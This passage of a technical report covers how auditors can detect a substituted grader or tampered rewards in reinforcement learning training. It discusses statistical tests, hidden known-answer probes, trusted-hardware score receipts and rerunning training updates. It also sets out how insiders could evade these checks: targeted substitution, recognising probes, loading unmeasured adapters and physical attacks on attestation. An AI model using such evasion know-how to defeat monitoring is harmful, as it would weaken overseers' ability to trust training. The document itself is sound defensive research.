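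The average is a poor way to detect a substitute grader that makes only a few scores far too high. Donoho and Jin's *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* describes a better test. At each of many cutoffs, the auditor counts the scores above it and measures how far the count exceeds the number expected from honest grading, in standard deviations. The test uses the largest excess. Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve and the substitute raises 819 of them by 4σ. The average moves by only 1.1 standard errors. But honest grading would put about 259 scores more than 4σ above the average, with a standard deviation of 16, and the substitute adds about 410, an excess of 25 standard deviations.

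The improvement disappears for smaller shifts. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) reviews the large-sample theory, in which the smallest detectable shift for a mixture this sparse is about 1.6σ. Eight million scores are too few to reach that limit. If the substitute raises 819 of them by 2σ, no cutoff gives an excess of more than about 1.25 standard deviations.

Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extended the theory beyond bell curves and found that the limit depends on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the substitute gives a certain score than the declared grader does. This makes a substitute harder to detect when the grader has few possible scores, because a false pass from a unit test or a false 10 from a judge looks the same as a correct one.

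A substitute is easiest to detect when it often gives scores the declared grader almost never gives. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) call such outputs "tells" in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. If the substitute produced a fraction ε of the scores, and a fraction q of those are tells, an auditor needs to examine about 3/(εq) scores for a 95% chance of finding one. Without tells, the number of scores needed to detect the substitute grows with 1/ε². At ε = 0.01%, with tells in half the substitute's scores, 60,000 scores would be enough. The full log would contain about 410 tells.

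### When honest scores drift

All the calculations above assume that the auditor knows how the declared grader's scores are distributed. That distribution keeps changing during reinforcement learning, because training is meant to raise the scores.

Suppose the average honest score rises steadily by one standard deviation (σ) over the 2,000 steps, and from step 1,001 a substitute raises 1% of scores by σ, which raises the average by 0.01σ. A change-point test that compares the two halves of the run finds a gap of about 0.5σ from learning alone, fifty times as large as the substitute's effect. If the auditor instead compares the 20 steps before the change with the 20 after it, learning contributes 0.01σ, the same as the substitute. But this comparison uses far fewer scores, so the substitute's shift is only about two standard errors.

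A second run cannot supply the missing baseline, because returns can differ widely even when the setup is the same. Chambon and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model twice with the same data, reward and settings. Between steps 1,000 and 9,000, returns averaged −0.14 in one run and +0.34 in the other. They could not identify the cause, which might have been noisier timing by the scoring service or chance differences early in training.

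Sudden changes can also have causes other than tampering. In the second of those runs, the scoring service returned many inconclusive results between steps 9,240 and 9,310, and at the worst point the software sent more than 40% of executions to a fallback. The average return during this period was +0.02. At the worst step the service reported no hard errors, so a monitor that counted only those would have missed the fault. A change-point test would probably have found it, but couldn't have distinguished it from tampering.

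Comparing servers within one step removes most of the drift, because all the servers are grading the same policy. Comparing near-identical answers from the same step does too. If two copies of a program get different verdicts from the declared unit tests, improvement in the policy can't explain the difference.

The auditor can also train a small model to predict the declared grader's score from the text of the episode, then test the differences between logged and predicted scores. The auditor should train this predictor on scores verified by replay, since otherwise it could learn the substitute's bias. When the policy writes better answers, the predicted scores should rise along with the logged ones, so much of the drift cancels out. The predictor needs fresh verified scores throughout the run because the policy will start to write answers unlike those it was trained on.

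A stand-in makes the test more sensitive, but not enough to reach the lowest target. If it explains 75% of the variance in honest scores, the remaining spread is half of σ and z doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6 at ε = 0.01%. For z to reach 3, the stand-in would have to explain about 99% of the variance, which would make it almost a copy of the grader.

Targeted substitution can defeat each of these remedies. If the router sends episodes to the substitute based on their content, every server receives the same share of false scores, and comparing servers reveals nothing. Scores for near-identical answers will agree if the substitute scores them all. A stand-in is weakest on rare subjects. Suppose the substitute raises 819 scores by σ on a subject with 8,192 episodes. With a perfect baseline for that subject, z would be about 9. But 30,000 randomly chosen verified scores would include only about 30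 on that subject. Their average is uncertain by 0.18σ, which is more than the 0.1σ by which the substitute moves the subject's average.

### Research on swapped models in commercial services

Customers who pay for a named AI model over the internet have a similar problem, because a reseller can send some of their requests to a cheaper model. Researchers have developed many tests for this substitution, and most examine the returned text.

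Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, evaluated a two-sample test for text. The test counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position, and compares the matches within each set of replies with those between the sets. When an 8-bit copy of a large model supplied 20% of the replies and the original supplied the rest, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. They concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined cheat, and considered trusted hardware more robust.

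Later tests did better, usually against substitutes that were less similar to the original. Zhang and colleagues asked services for random numbers and strings, because each model's answers to such requests are skewed in their own way. With 80 requests, they detected a substitute that answered 30% of requests 85% of the time, after excluding pairs of models that were too similar to test. *KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts near the limit of a model's knowledge. With two rounds of questions, the substitute had to answer between 15% and 55% of requests for the test to detect it 95% of the time.

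*API-TAIL* (October 2026) aims to detect lower rates of substitution. The auditor runs the claimed model over each returned text and scores how unlikely the text is under that model, compared with text the model would typically write. Honest services use different temperatures and other settings, which shift the scores of the whole batch, so the auditor picks the temperature that best centres the scores on zero. The auditor then counts the replies that still score more than three standard deviations above zero. The alarm threshold is set by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

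When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the main substitutes 33%, 69%, 89% and 100% of the time, depending on the claimed model and the kind of request. At 5% substitution, these rates fell to 9%, 19%, 29% and 95%. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 ordinary honest services. The hardest substitute to detect was the claimed model's previous release, served from the developer's own platform. On longer replies, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even at 25% substitution.

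These methods transfer best to AI judges that write explanations. API-TAIL would need the judge's weights. An auditor with the weights could also replay the judge, but API-TAIL does not require logged seeds. The declaration would also help because it fixes the judge's settings, so the auditor would have fewer honest configurations to allow for.

A low substitution rate would still be difficult to detect. Suppose 1% of the declared judge's 2,457,600 replies are surprising enough to count, and a substitute writes 0.1% of the replies, half of which count. The substitute adds about 1,200 surprising replies, which puts the total nearly eight standard deviations above the expected number. But the total would rise by about as much if the declared judge's own rate of surprising replies increased from 1% to 1.05%.

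A judge's style may also change with the episodes it reads. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied conversations that one model starts and another takes over. A classifier identified DeepSeek's replies as not Claude Sonnet's 97% of the time in DeepSeek's own conversations, but only 72% of the time after DeepSeek took over from Sonnet, because DeepSeek imitated the style of the earlier replies. Tests calibrated on fresh conversations also wrongly flagged some honest models in long ones, and flagged one of them every time.

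Tian addresses this by sending the same conversation to the genuine model several times and ranking the suspect reply among the genuine ones. With four genuine replies for each of four turns, this method caught 81% of substitutions and raised false alarms in 5.6% of honest conversations. An auditor could similarly compare a judge's explanation with fresh explanations of the same episode, but would again need access to the judge.

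The text tests are much less useful for graders that return one number. A whole number from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, single coin flips never distinguished related Qwen models reliably within 48 requests, while some longer random strings did so in one request. Bruckner's test used only one-word answers and wrongly accepted or rejected a model's claimed identity 7.3% of the time, but it needed 40 questions, each repeated many times. In an ordinary training log, each score belongs to a different episode, and a reward model would return nearly the same number each time if a question were repeated.

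Two further methods train a model to change the text it writes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, train a model to favour a secret set of words in its reasoning summaries, so that an auditor who knows the set can recognise the summaries. A developer could do this with a judge's explanations, but the mark would authenticate only the explanation, not the score beside it. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) mentions GhostPrint, a method that trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. An insider could train a substitute judge in the same way, or keep the declared judge's text and change the score.

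### Slipping in episodes with known scores

An auditor can test the grading system directly with known-answer probes, which are episodes the declared grader has already scored in a trusted setting. The auditor mixes these into the ordinary stream. If the wrong score comes back, something on the serving path differs from what was declared. Drift in the policy does not affect the test, because the correct score of a fixed episode stays the same under a frozen grader.

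If the episodes a substitute grader scores are chosen at random, the auditor needs as many probes as replays to detect it. For a 95% chance of detecting a substitute that scores 0.01% of episodes, that is about 30,000 probes, or 15 per step in the example run.

Probes work only if nobody on the serving path can recognise them, since an insider could otherwise send them to the declared grader and everything else to the substitute. Cai and colleagues describe how resellers can do the same by matching incoming questions against known benchmarks. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of probes of several common types while wrongly flagging 1% of real requests. It did worse on factual questions like those in *KBF*, missing all of them when it had seen no examples of that type and catching 40% after seeing one.

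In a training run, a convincing probe has to resemble the current policy's writing, belong to a plausible task and arrive in a group of sixteen. An insider could recognize an old episode by its style, and would recognize an exact copy of a recent one if they kept a list of hashes. They could also identify a probe by where it came from, so probes should enter through the servers that run the policy. The trainer must drop the probes from the update, but it should receive the list of them only after the developer has committed to that step's scores.

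Chambon and colleagues considered sending fixed programs with known running times to their scoring service during training to detect and correct for slowdowns. They decided against it because a few such probes would give a noisy estimate, while many would compete with training for the service's capacity and could slow it down. They thought live probes were better suited to checking the service's health than to correcting rewards at every step.

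Their first objection is strong for graders that measure speed. Repeated timings of the same program on the same test had an average standard deviation of about 12 milliseconds, so detecting a slowdown of 5 milliseconds at three standard errors would take about 55 timings. The objection is weaker for a reward model or ordinary unit tests, where one wrong score can be enough to detect a substitute. Running 15 probes per step would add little load, though it could matter if each probe needed a large sandbox and ran for many minutes.

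The hardest probe to recognise is a real episode that the auditor selects after the developer has committed to its score, and checking that score is the same as replay. Artificial probes are most useful for situations that real episodes rarely cover. For example, the auditor could insert answers that praise a particular politician before the policy has learned to write many of them. If the insider uses the substitute grader only on episodes with certain content, they can't easily exempt convincing probes without also exempting the answers the attack is meant to reward. As with edited episodes, this works only if the auditor picks the politician the attack favours.

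## Can trusted hardware show which grader answered?

Replay and statistical tests check for a substitute grader using records that the developer's own software wrote. A grader server could instead sign each score it returns. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that a signed receipt is still a statement by the party the auditor is checking for cheating, so signing adds little on an ordinary server. Anyone who runs the server can copy the signing key and use it to sign a substitute's scores. Trusted hardware is supposed to let only the declared grader's software use the key.

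### From startup to a signed score

The protected part of the server is usually a confidential virtual machine. This is a software computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that administrators of the physical machine cannot read or change it. Intel calls its version TDX and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. A grader server of this kind would start in five steps:

1. The processor hashes the software that it loads into the confidential virtual machine. The result is called the measurement.
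2. That software hashes the grader's weights and stops if the result differs from the declared hash.
3. The software creates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the hash of the public key and a random number chosen by the auditor. The random number shows that the report is new.
5. The auditor follows a chain of certificates from the report's signature to the chip maker, compares the measurement with the hash of the approved software, and records the public key.

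*Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for safety tests whose results outsiders can verify, ties its key to the hardware in much the same way.

These steps show what the server loaded. But *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that attestation guarantees nothing about what a device computes afterwards, so each score also needs its own receipt. Requesting a fresh report from the processor for every score would be slow. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, measured about 98 milliseconds per report on Amazon's cloud. At that speed, 8,192,000 reports would take about 223 hours of machine time. Signing each score with the key from step 3 is much faster. Even at 1,000 signatures per second, signing every score in the run would take less than two and a half hours. *Trusted Model Environment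 for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) saves more time by hashing the weights once at startup and reusing that hash in every later signature.

### A sample receipt

The closest published design to a score receipt is for evaluating applications for public grants. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that an AI judge running in trusted hardware sign a record for each application. The record ties the application and the judge's full input to the model, the rubric, the output and the time. An applicant who appeals can then have an auditor confirm that the agency used the declared judge, without the applicant or the auditor seeing the model's weights.

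A receipt from the AI judge in the example run might look like this (with the hashes shortened):

| Field | Sample value | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | Step 700, episode 2,863,412 | The log explains any other receipt for this episode |
| Episode hash | 9c41…e07a | The logged episode has this hash |
| Grader hash | 51fe…83b2 | The declared judge's weights have this hash |
| Prompt hash | c7d0…194f | The declared template, filled in with this episode, has this hash |
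| Settings | Temperature 0.7, attempt 1, seed 88213 | The settings match the declaration and the seed follows the committed rule |
| Reply hash | e2a6…5d10 | The logged reply has this hash |
| Score | 7 | The declared parsing rule reads a 7 from the reply |
| Counter | 214,906 | Receipts 214,905 and 214,907 from this server also exist |
| Public key | 3b88…c2d5 | The key appears in a valid attestation report |
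| Signature | 64 bytes | The signature fits the key and all the fields above |

At about 300 bytes each, receipts for the whole run would take 2.5 GB. A program can check all of them, so the auditor does not need to sample.

The counter rises by one with every score the server signs. If an insider asks the judge for five verdicts and keeps the best one, four numbers will be missing from the receipts. The insider could try to hide the extra calls by starting a second copy of the server, which would have its own key and counter. To prevent this, the developer should send the auditor each server's public key before the server begins scoring, and the auditor should reject receipts signed with any other key. The developer should also include each server's latest counter value in the root it sends out at every step. Otherwise, an insider could delete the last few receipts without leaving a gap.

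Jin and colleagues tested whether their system could detect tampering with such evidence. The system proves that an AI agent's answer passed through a declared safety filter. They altered a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100, and the checks caught every change. These tests cover only crude tampering with finished evidence. An insider would more likely look for a way to affect the score without changing any of the hashes.

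### What the hashes have to cover

A small file loaded after startup could do this. An adapter is a set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while leaving the original file as it was. If the server hashes the base weights and then loads an adapter that favours one politician, the grader hash in the receipt will still be correct. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, therefore hash any adapter separately, along with the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). A grader's measurement should cover the following, either directly or through hashes that the measured software checks:

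- the weights, tokenizer and every adapter
- the judge's prompt and rubric
- the code that runs the model
- the code that builds the grader's input, including the step that removes private reasoning
- the code that reads a score from the reply
- all settings, including those that the server loads later

The last item would have covered the settings that flipped the KAT-Coder team's rewards.

Forbidding late changes is simpler than tracking them. The AI company Cohere sells a service that lets customers verify the protected machine running their model. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the measurement covers the boot process, a read-only file system and a policy that lets only approved programs run. An adapter outside the approved files should then fail to load.

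Unit tests pose an extra risk because they run code that the policy wrote. If that code runs in the same protected machine as the signing key and exploits a security hole, it could sign its own score. Jin and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in their system, where the developer loads an unmeasured agent next to the measured filter. The policy's code should run in a separate sandbox that passes only the results to the signing software. The sandbox needs attestation too, or an insider could send false results to the signing software.

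Attestation is harder when the judge runs on an outside service. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the protected software used only models hosted by outside companies. The attestation showed which service the software called, but not which weights the service used.

Somebody also has to decide which measurement is correct. A hash that matches the developer's published value is reassuring only if an independent person has read the corresponding code. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved hashes, because an organisation that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. Cohere still writes its own lists, but it signs them and records them in a public log that outsiders can inspect, which makes it difficult to change them without anyone noticing.

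Attestation also cannot correct a fault in approved code. If the declared software passes private reasoning to the judge by mistake, the processor will still sign a valid report. The auditor would find the fault by checking the prompt hash.

### Joining the processor and the GPU

The processor's report covers the confidential virtual machine, but the grader's arithmetic happens on a GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each recent NVIDIA data-centre GPU has a private key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its identity, firmware and settings. The confidential virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a secret session key to encrypt the traffic between them.

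The auditor needs both reports and evidence that they describe the same server. Chantasantitam and colleagues put the GPU's report inside the evidence that the processor signs. In Cohere's service, the customer's software checks the evidence for both chips, confirms that the encryption key belongs to the protected machine, and sends no data if a check fails. An auditor should also confirm that debugging is off on both chips, because debugging tools can give an operator access to protected memory.

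Graders that span several GPUs need more protection because the GPUs exchange partial results. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that on NVIDIA's Hopper generation, one confidential virtual machine takes all eight GPUs in a server, and traffic between them is unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts that traffic for up to eight GPUs. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs.

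Even with encryption, some parts of a server can remain unverifiable. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a Blackwell server in which several customers can share the switches that connect the GPUs. A customer could verify the processor, the GPUs and the apparent state of the connections, but not the program that configures the switches or the routes it had set. The server's operator, who in a training run is the developer, controls that program.

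A reward model can often run on one GPU, which avoids the problem. For example, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision take up 140 GB, and a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, has 183 GB of usable memory. A much larger AI judge would need several GPUs.

### What it costs in speed

In their comparison of methods for detecting swapped models, Cai and colleagues also measured the performance overhead of trusted hardware by serving an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 with and without protection. Two studies from 2026 tested newer chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used up to eight B200s, and Yin and Wang used the B300. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang at Phala, both confidential computing companies.

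| Source | Setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100, 64 requests at once | 2.9% |
| Cai and colleagues | One H100, one request at a time | 15.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Under 1% on most workloads |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, recommended settings | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, recommended settings | About 3% |
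| Yin and Wang | One B300, default settings, busy server | 13–27% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, modified software | 1.0–7.5% |

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data, since the GPU's own arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Every transfer between the protected processor and the GPU adds a fixed delay, and generating text requires transfers for every token. Standard serving software is designed to overlap these transfers with other work, which protected mode prevents. For one model, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed by changing a single setting.

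Graders process much more text than they generate, so these figures need adjusting. The loss should be smaller on one GPU, because a reward model processes the episode in a single pass and returns one number. It is larger on several GPUs, because processing a long input involves heavy encrypted traffic between them. With eight B200s and inputs of 1,024 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% when the model generated 256 tokens and about 1% when it generated 2,048. In another test, which split part of the model across pairs of GPUs, the loss was 9% for inputs of about 4,000 tokens and 14.5% for inputs of about 32,000. A large judge that processes 10,000 tokens and generates 500 could therefore lose around 10%. When Asad and Grunseid divided a different model in a way that needed less traffic, the loss was about 2% on the longest inputs.

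Even the higher figures are affordable for grading. At the earlier estimate of $60 for 30,000 replays, scoring 4,096,000 episodes with a 70-billion-parameter reward model would cost about $8,200, and a 15% slowdown would add about $1,200.

Adoption lags behind the hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates attested inference as feasible in the near term and suggests that providers could comply with a legal requirement for it within two to three years. The paper found that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document such a service for customers. Companies may use the technology internally without saying so, but an outside auditor could not rely on undisclosed use.

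### Making the trainer refuse unsigned scores

Even with a valid receipt for every episode, the trainer could still use other numbers.

It therefore has to reject any score without a valid receipt. Before each update, it would carry out five checks:

1. The signature belongs to a registered grader server.
2. The episode hash in the receipt matches the exact tokens that the trainer is about to use.
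3. The grader, prompt and settings are the declared ones for this type of task.
4. No earlier update has used the receipt.
5. The reward follows from the signed score by the declared processing.

The second check prevents an insider from attaching a high score to a different answer. The fifth means the trainer should compute the reward itself instead of accepting one from the serving path.

A strict trainer would also refuse the default scores that many serving paths supply after a timeout. The developer could have the trainer drop those episodes, or could run the declared fallback in a protected machine that signs its own receipts. Dropping them also lets an insider bias training without forging anything, because trusted hardware does not stop anyone from cutting a connection. For example, an insider could block the receipts for answers critical of a politician, which would remove those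 answers from training. The trainer therefore still needs the caps on dropped episodes, and the auditor still needs to grade those episodes afterwards.

An insider with access to the trainer's code could delete these checks, so the trainer needs attestation as well. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system that attests fine-tuning as well as single answers. It records hashes of the starting model, the data, the settings and the resulting model, and a verifier can link one record to the next. For a reinforcement learning run, these links could connect the receipts to a batch of rewards, and that batch to the updated weights. Taking these measurements added less than 11% to the time of common operations, on top of the protected machine's own overhead, but the tests used one GPU and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

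Asad and Grunseid found that protected training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, entirely because of encrypted traffic between the GPUs. They did not test training across several servers, which a frontier run requires. A 10% slowdown matters much more for the trainer than for the graders, because it affects the most expensive part of the run.

One way to reduce the overhead is to protect only part of the trainer. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a design for privacy-preserving training on older GPUs, keeps the model and the code that updates it inside a protected processor. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations, and the protected processor checks them by repeating a random sample. For a frontier model, the protected part might have to hold terabytes of data and exchange much of it with the GPUs at every step.

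A smaller protected program could check the receipts, compute the advantages and sign the finished batch. It would need only an ordinary server processor, since a step of the example run has 4,096 receipts. This would protect the path from the grader to the batch, but the developer would need other evidence that the trainer used that batch.

### The developer holds the machines

Chip makers sell trusted hardware mainly to customers who rent computers from a cloud company and do not want to trust its staff. An AI developer that attests its own graders may own the building, employ the technicians and have months of unsupervised access to the hardware.

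Published physical attacks have undermined attestation on current server processors from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers behind one attack as saying it also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on the processor. A successful attacker could produce a report that passes the auditor's checks while a substitute grader supplies the scores.

The manufacturers do not promise protection against these attacks. Intel (2025) responded that they remain outside the scope of its product, and AMD (2025) gave the same reason for not planning mitigations. Nertney and Mandakolathur list basic physical attacks among the threats that NVIDIA's design addresses, but exclude sophisticated ones.

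The objection is decisive if the auditor suspects the company as a whole. It is weaker if the suspect is an engineer who can edit the serving code remotely but has no reason to enter the data centre. To switch graders despite trusted hardware, that engineer would need physical access to particular machines, specialist skills and enough time to work unnoticed, rather than just changing one line of configuration.

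Tamper evidence makes such access easier to detect. The auditor could put numbered seals on the grader servers, install cameras that the developer does not control, and inspect both at unannounced times. This is practical because a run has far fewer grader servers than training servers. The auditor should also record the identity of every chip before sealing the machines, and accept receipts only from those chips. Otherwise, an insider could compromise a genuine server somewhere else and sign false scores with it. Seals reveal an intrusion only after it happens, and only if somebody inspects them.

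Independent custody is stronger. An outside company could keep the grader servers in its own data centre, and the developer could send the episodes there over an encrypted connection. At 40 kilobytes per episode, the example run would send about 164 MB per ten-minute step, which an ordinary office connection could handle. Grading with unit tests that need large repositories would require sending more data.

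If an outside company holds the hardware, its staff could attack it to read the developer's episodes or copy its reward model. The developer would need contracts, inspections and perhaps its own seals to guard against this. But an insider at the developer who wanted to substitute a grader would then need an accomplice at the outside company.

Replay does not depend on the grader server's hardware, so it can expose a false score even if the receipt is a perfect forgery. An auditor with receipts for every episode should therefore still replay a random sample, preferably on machines the developer has never held.

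### Dependence on the chip makers

The auditor also has to trust the chips' manufacturers, no matter who holds the machines. Attestation fails if a manufacturer loses control of its signing keys, ships faulty firmware or secretly helps a government. Outsiders can examine only part of the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's GPU protection, lists proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles for security researchers.

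On its Intel machines, Cohere shows outdated firmware as a warning instead of a failure, since an old version can be acceptable if its known faults are irrelevant to the customer. Before the run, an auditor should set a minimum firmware version and decide how to treat a server's receipts if someone later discovers a serious fault in its firmware.

Bicakci suggests using trusted hardware from several manufacturers for important decisions. A developer could run half its graders on Intel processors and half on AMD, and compare their scores on the same episodes. But both halves would still depend on NVIDIA if they used its GPUs. *FlashProve-Next* notes that this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that runs its graders on those chips would have to move them to other hardware or use cryptographic proofs that need no trusted chip, which take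 far more computing.

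## Can it be shown that the logged scores are the ones that trained the model?

A trainer that receives a correct, signed score might still rescale it twice, overwrite it with an old value, or give the answer no weight in the update. It might also attach correct scores to the wrong answers. Suppose answers 1, 5, 9 and 13 in a group of sixteen pass their tests, and a bug shifts the scores by one place. Answers 2, 6, 10 and 14 then get an advantage of +1.73, while the four that passed get −0.58. The group's average and spread stay the same, and every receipt is still valid.

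### Comparing both ends of the path

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, tested which checks find faults like these. They trained policies on four simulated control tasks, such as controlling a pendulum, with the simulator and the trainer running as separate programs. They altered observations, actions, rewards or end-of-episode signals as these passed between the two programs. A reward might become zero, repeat the previous step's value, or be swapped with the reward from a parallel simulation. They altered a single value in some runs, and 1% or all of the values of one kind in others.

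Learning curves did not reveal most of the faults. Unless every value was wrong, a fixed threshold for improvement flagged at most 10% of runs, and a comparison with ten fault-free runs flagged at most 21%. Testing the finished policies helped little, because 723 of the 728 faulty runs that passed both checks scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. When Gou and Lu replaced every pendulum reward with zero, the trainer's log showed a return of 0, the best possible result, but the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

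They then kept a step ledger, which records each value where it leaves one program and again where it reaches the other. Comparing the two records line by line exposed the fault and located the first wrong value in all 585 faulty runs on the three tasks where they tried it. It raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault. On the pendulum task, the ledger added a median of 3% to training time.

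Gou and Lu point out that the perfect detection rate follows from their definition of a fault as any difference between the two records. Their more useful finding is that a log of rewards kept only on the trainer's side missed every fault that occurred while the rewards were on their way to the trainer. An auditor of the example run therefore needs one list from the graders and another from the trainer. At 16 bytes per episode, each list would take about 130 MB.

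The experiments used small simulations, a single training program and three random seeds, and the faults imitated accidents. To guard against tampering by an insider, the graders' list should come from committed scores or signed receipts. The ledger also tracks rewards only until they reach the trainer. In twelve runs, the altered value had no effect on the finished weights because the trainer never read it. A trainer could also fail to read a correct reward, and the two lists would still match.

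### Recomputing the advantages

The easiest way to examine what the trainer computed is to have it log the advantage it gave each episode. The auditor then recomputes the advantages from the committed scores, using the declared processing, and compares them with the log. This takes seconds on an ordinary computer, so the auditor can check all 8,192,000 episodes instead of a sample. The shifted scores above would produce eight wrong advantages in the group, and a single overwritten reward would usually change all sixteen.

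The declaration has to be precise enough for the numbers to match. For example, some software divides by 15 instead of 16 when computing the standard deviation, which lowers the advantage of a passing answer in the earlier group from +1.73 to +1.68. The auditor also needs to know whether the trainer adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

But the trainer still has to turn the advantage into an update. It multiplies the advantage by other factors, may ignore tokens whose probability has already changed a lot, and may add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier model. An insider could log the right advantage for an answer and then set that answer's weight in the update to zero.

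### Rerunning the updates

To check the update itself, the auditor can load the weights and optimiser state saved before a step, repeat the step with the logged episodes and committed scores, and compare the resulting weights with those the developer committed to. The optimiser state is the training algorithm's running record of earlier updates. The auditor does not need to regenerate the episodes.

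Suppose the policy in the example run has 32 billion parameters. At 32-bit precision, the weights and optimiser state take about 384 GB. Saving them every 20 steps would take 38 TB of storage, which would cost about $770 a month at the price used earlier. The developer would also commit to a hash of the weights after every step. Each step trains on about 41 million tokens, so repeating one update would take roughly 5.5 hours of H100 time, or $11. Repeating all 2,000 updates would cost about $22,000. The cost rises with the size of the policy, so a frontier developer might prefer to repeat only a sample of the updates.

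Rerunning a random sample of segments could miss an insider who logs an honest run and then, in a single step, swaps in weights trained elsewhere on other scores. Every other step would pass, so, as with a single false score, the auditor would have to rerun 95% of the run for a 95% chance of finding the swap. But a swap would probably change the weights far more than ordinary training does, so the auditor should measure how much the weights change across every segment and rerun the segments with the largest changes. If the insider spread the swap over 20 of the 100 saved segments to make it less conspicuous, rerunning 13 randomly chosen segments would give a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

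The auditor should not choose which training segments to rerun by the size of the change alone. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on earlier methods that reran the segments with the largest changes. The chain of hashes must also end with the weights of the released model to tie the log to the right run.

The new weights should match bit for bit, because one answer supplies only about 1/4,096 of an update, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences could hide a false reward.

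### Finding the first step where two runs differ

Training is hard to reproduce exactly on different hardware. In their 2024 conference paper *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got identical models from repeated runs on one type of GPU but different models across GPU types, even with the same data order and random seed.

The method is "optimistic" in that the customer accepts the trained model unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor then repeats the training, and both sides put hashes of their weights in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, the two sides compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint where the weights differ. With a hash for each of 2,000 steps, this takes 11 comparisons. A judge can then examine one step instead of the whole run.

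The trainer calculates at 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer so that honest runs match. Two GPUs can still round differently when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, so the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor copies that choice in these close cases. Srivastava and colleagues used this method on three types of GPU to exactly reproduce the training of an image model with 23 million parameters and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, which has 117 million.

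The trainer took 1.2–1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3–1.7 times. For GPT-2, the rounding records came to about 20 MB per step, although the auditor needed only around 20 corrections. The records also give a dishonest trainer a little freedom to choose among the models that different rounding decisions would produce. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough to plant a chosen backdoor, but leave a full analysis to future work.

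Verde has two or more trainers do the same job from the start and uses a referee with little computing power to settle disagreements. Each trainer sends hashes from, say, 20 points in the run. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes differ, and the trainers rerun that interval, hashing more often. In a 2,000-step run, the intervals would shrink from 100 steps to 5 to 1, so each trainer would repeat about 5% of the run. The trainers then hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step. The referee repeats only the first operation on which they differ, such as one matrix multiplication.

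Arun and colleagues avoid the need for rounding records by making every GPU add numbers in the same order, which limits how much work each GPU can do in parallel. On an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter one took 126% longer. The software handles only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, whereas frontier developers train on thousands of GPUs, mostly at lower precision.

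The second trainer could train on the logged episodes, but it must take its rewards from the committed scores, because two trainers given the same false rewards will produce matching results. Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, so it would help against an engineer who controls one training cluster, but not against an executive who can direct both.

### Proving a step without revealing the model

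Rerunning an update gives the auditor access to the policy's weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this, because it lets anyone check that a computer carried out a stated calculation without seeing the private inputs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to apply such proofs to frontier training in June 2026. Their plan has four parts:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the data and a training specification, which describes every operation in a step.
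2. A device controlled by the auditor hashes the traffic between servers.
3. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results, six per layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes.
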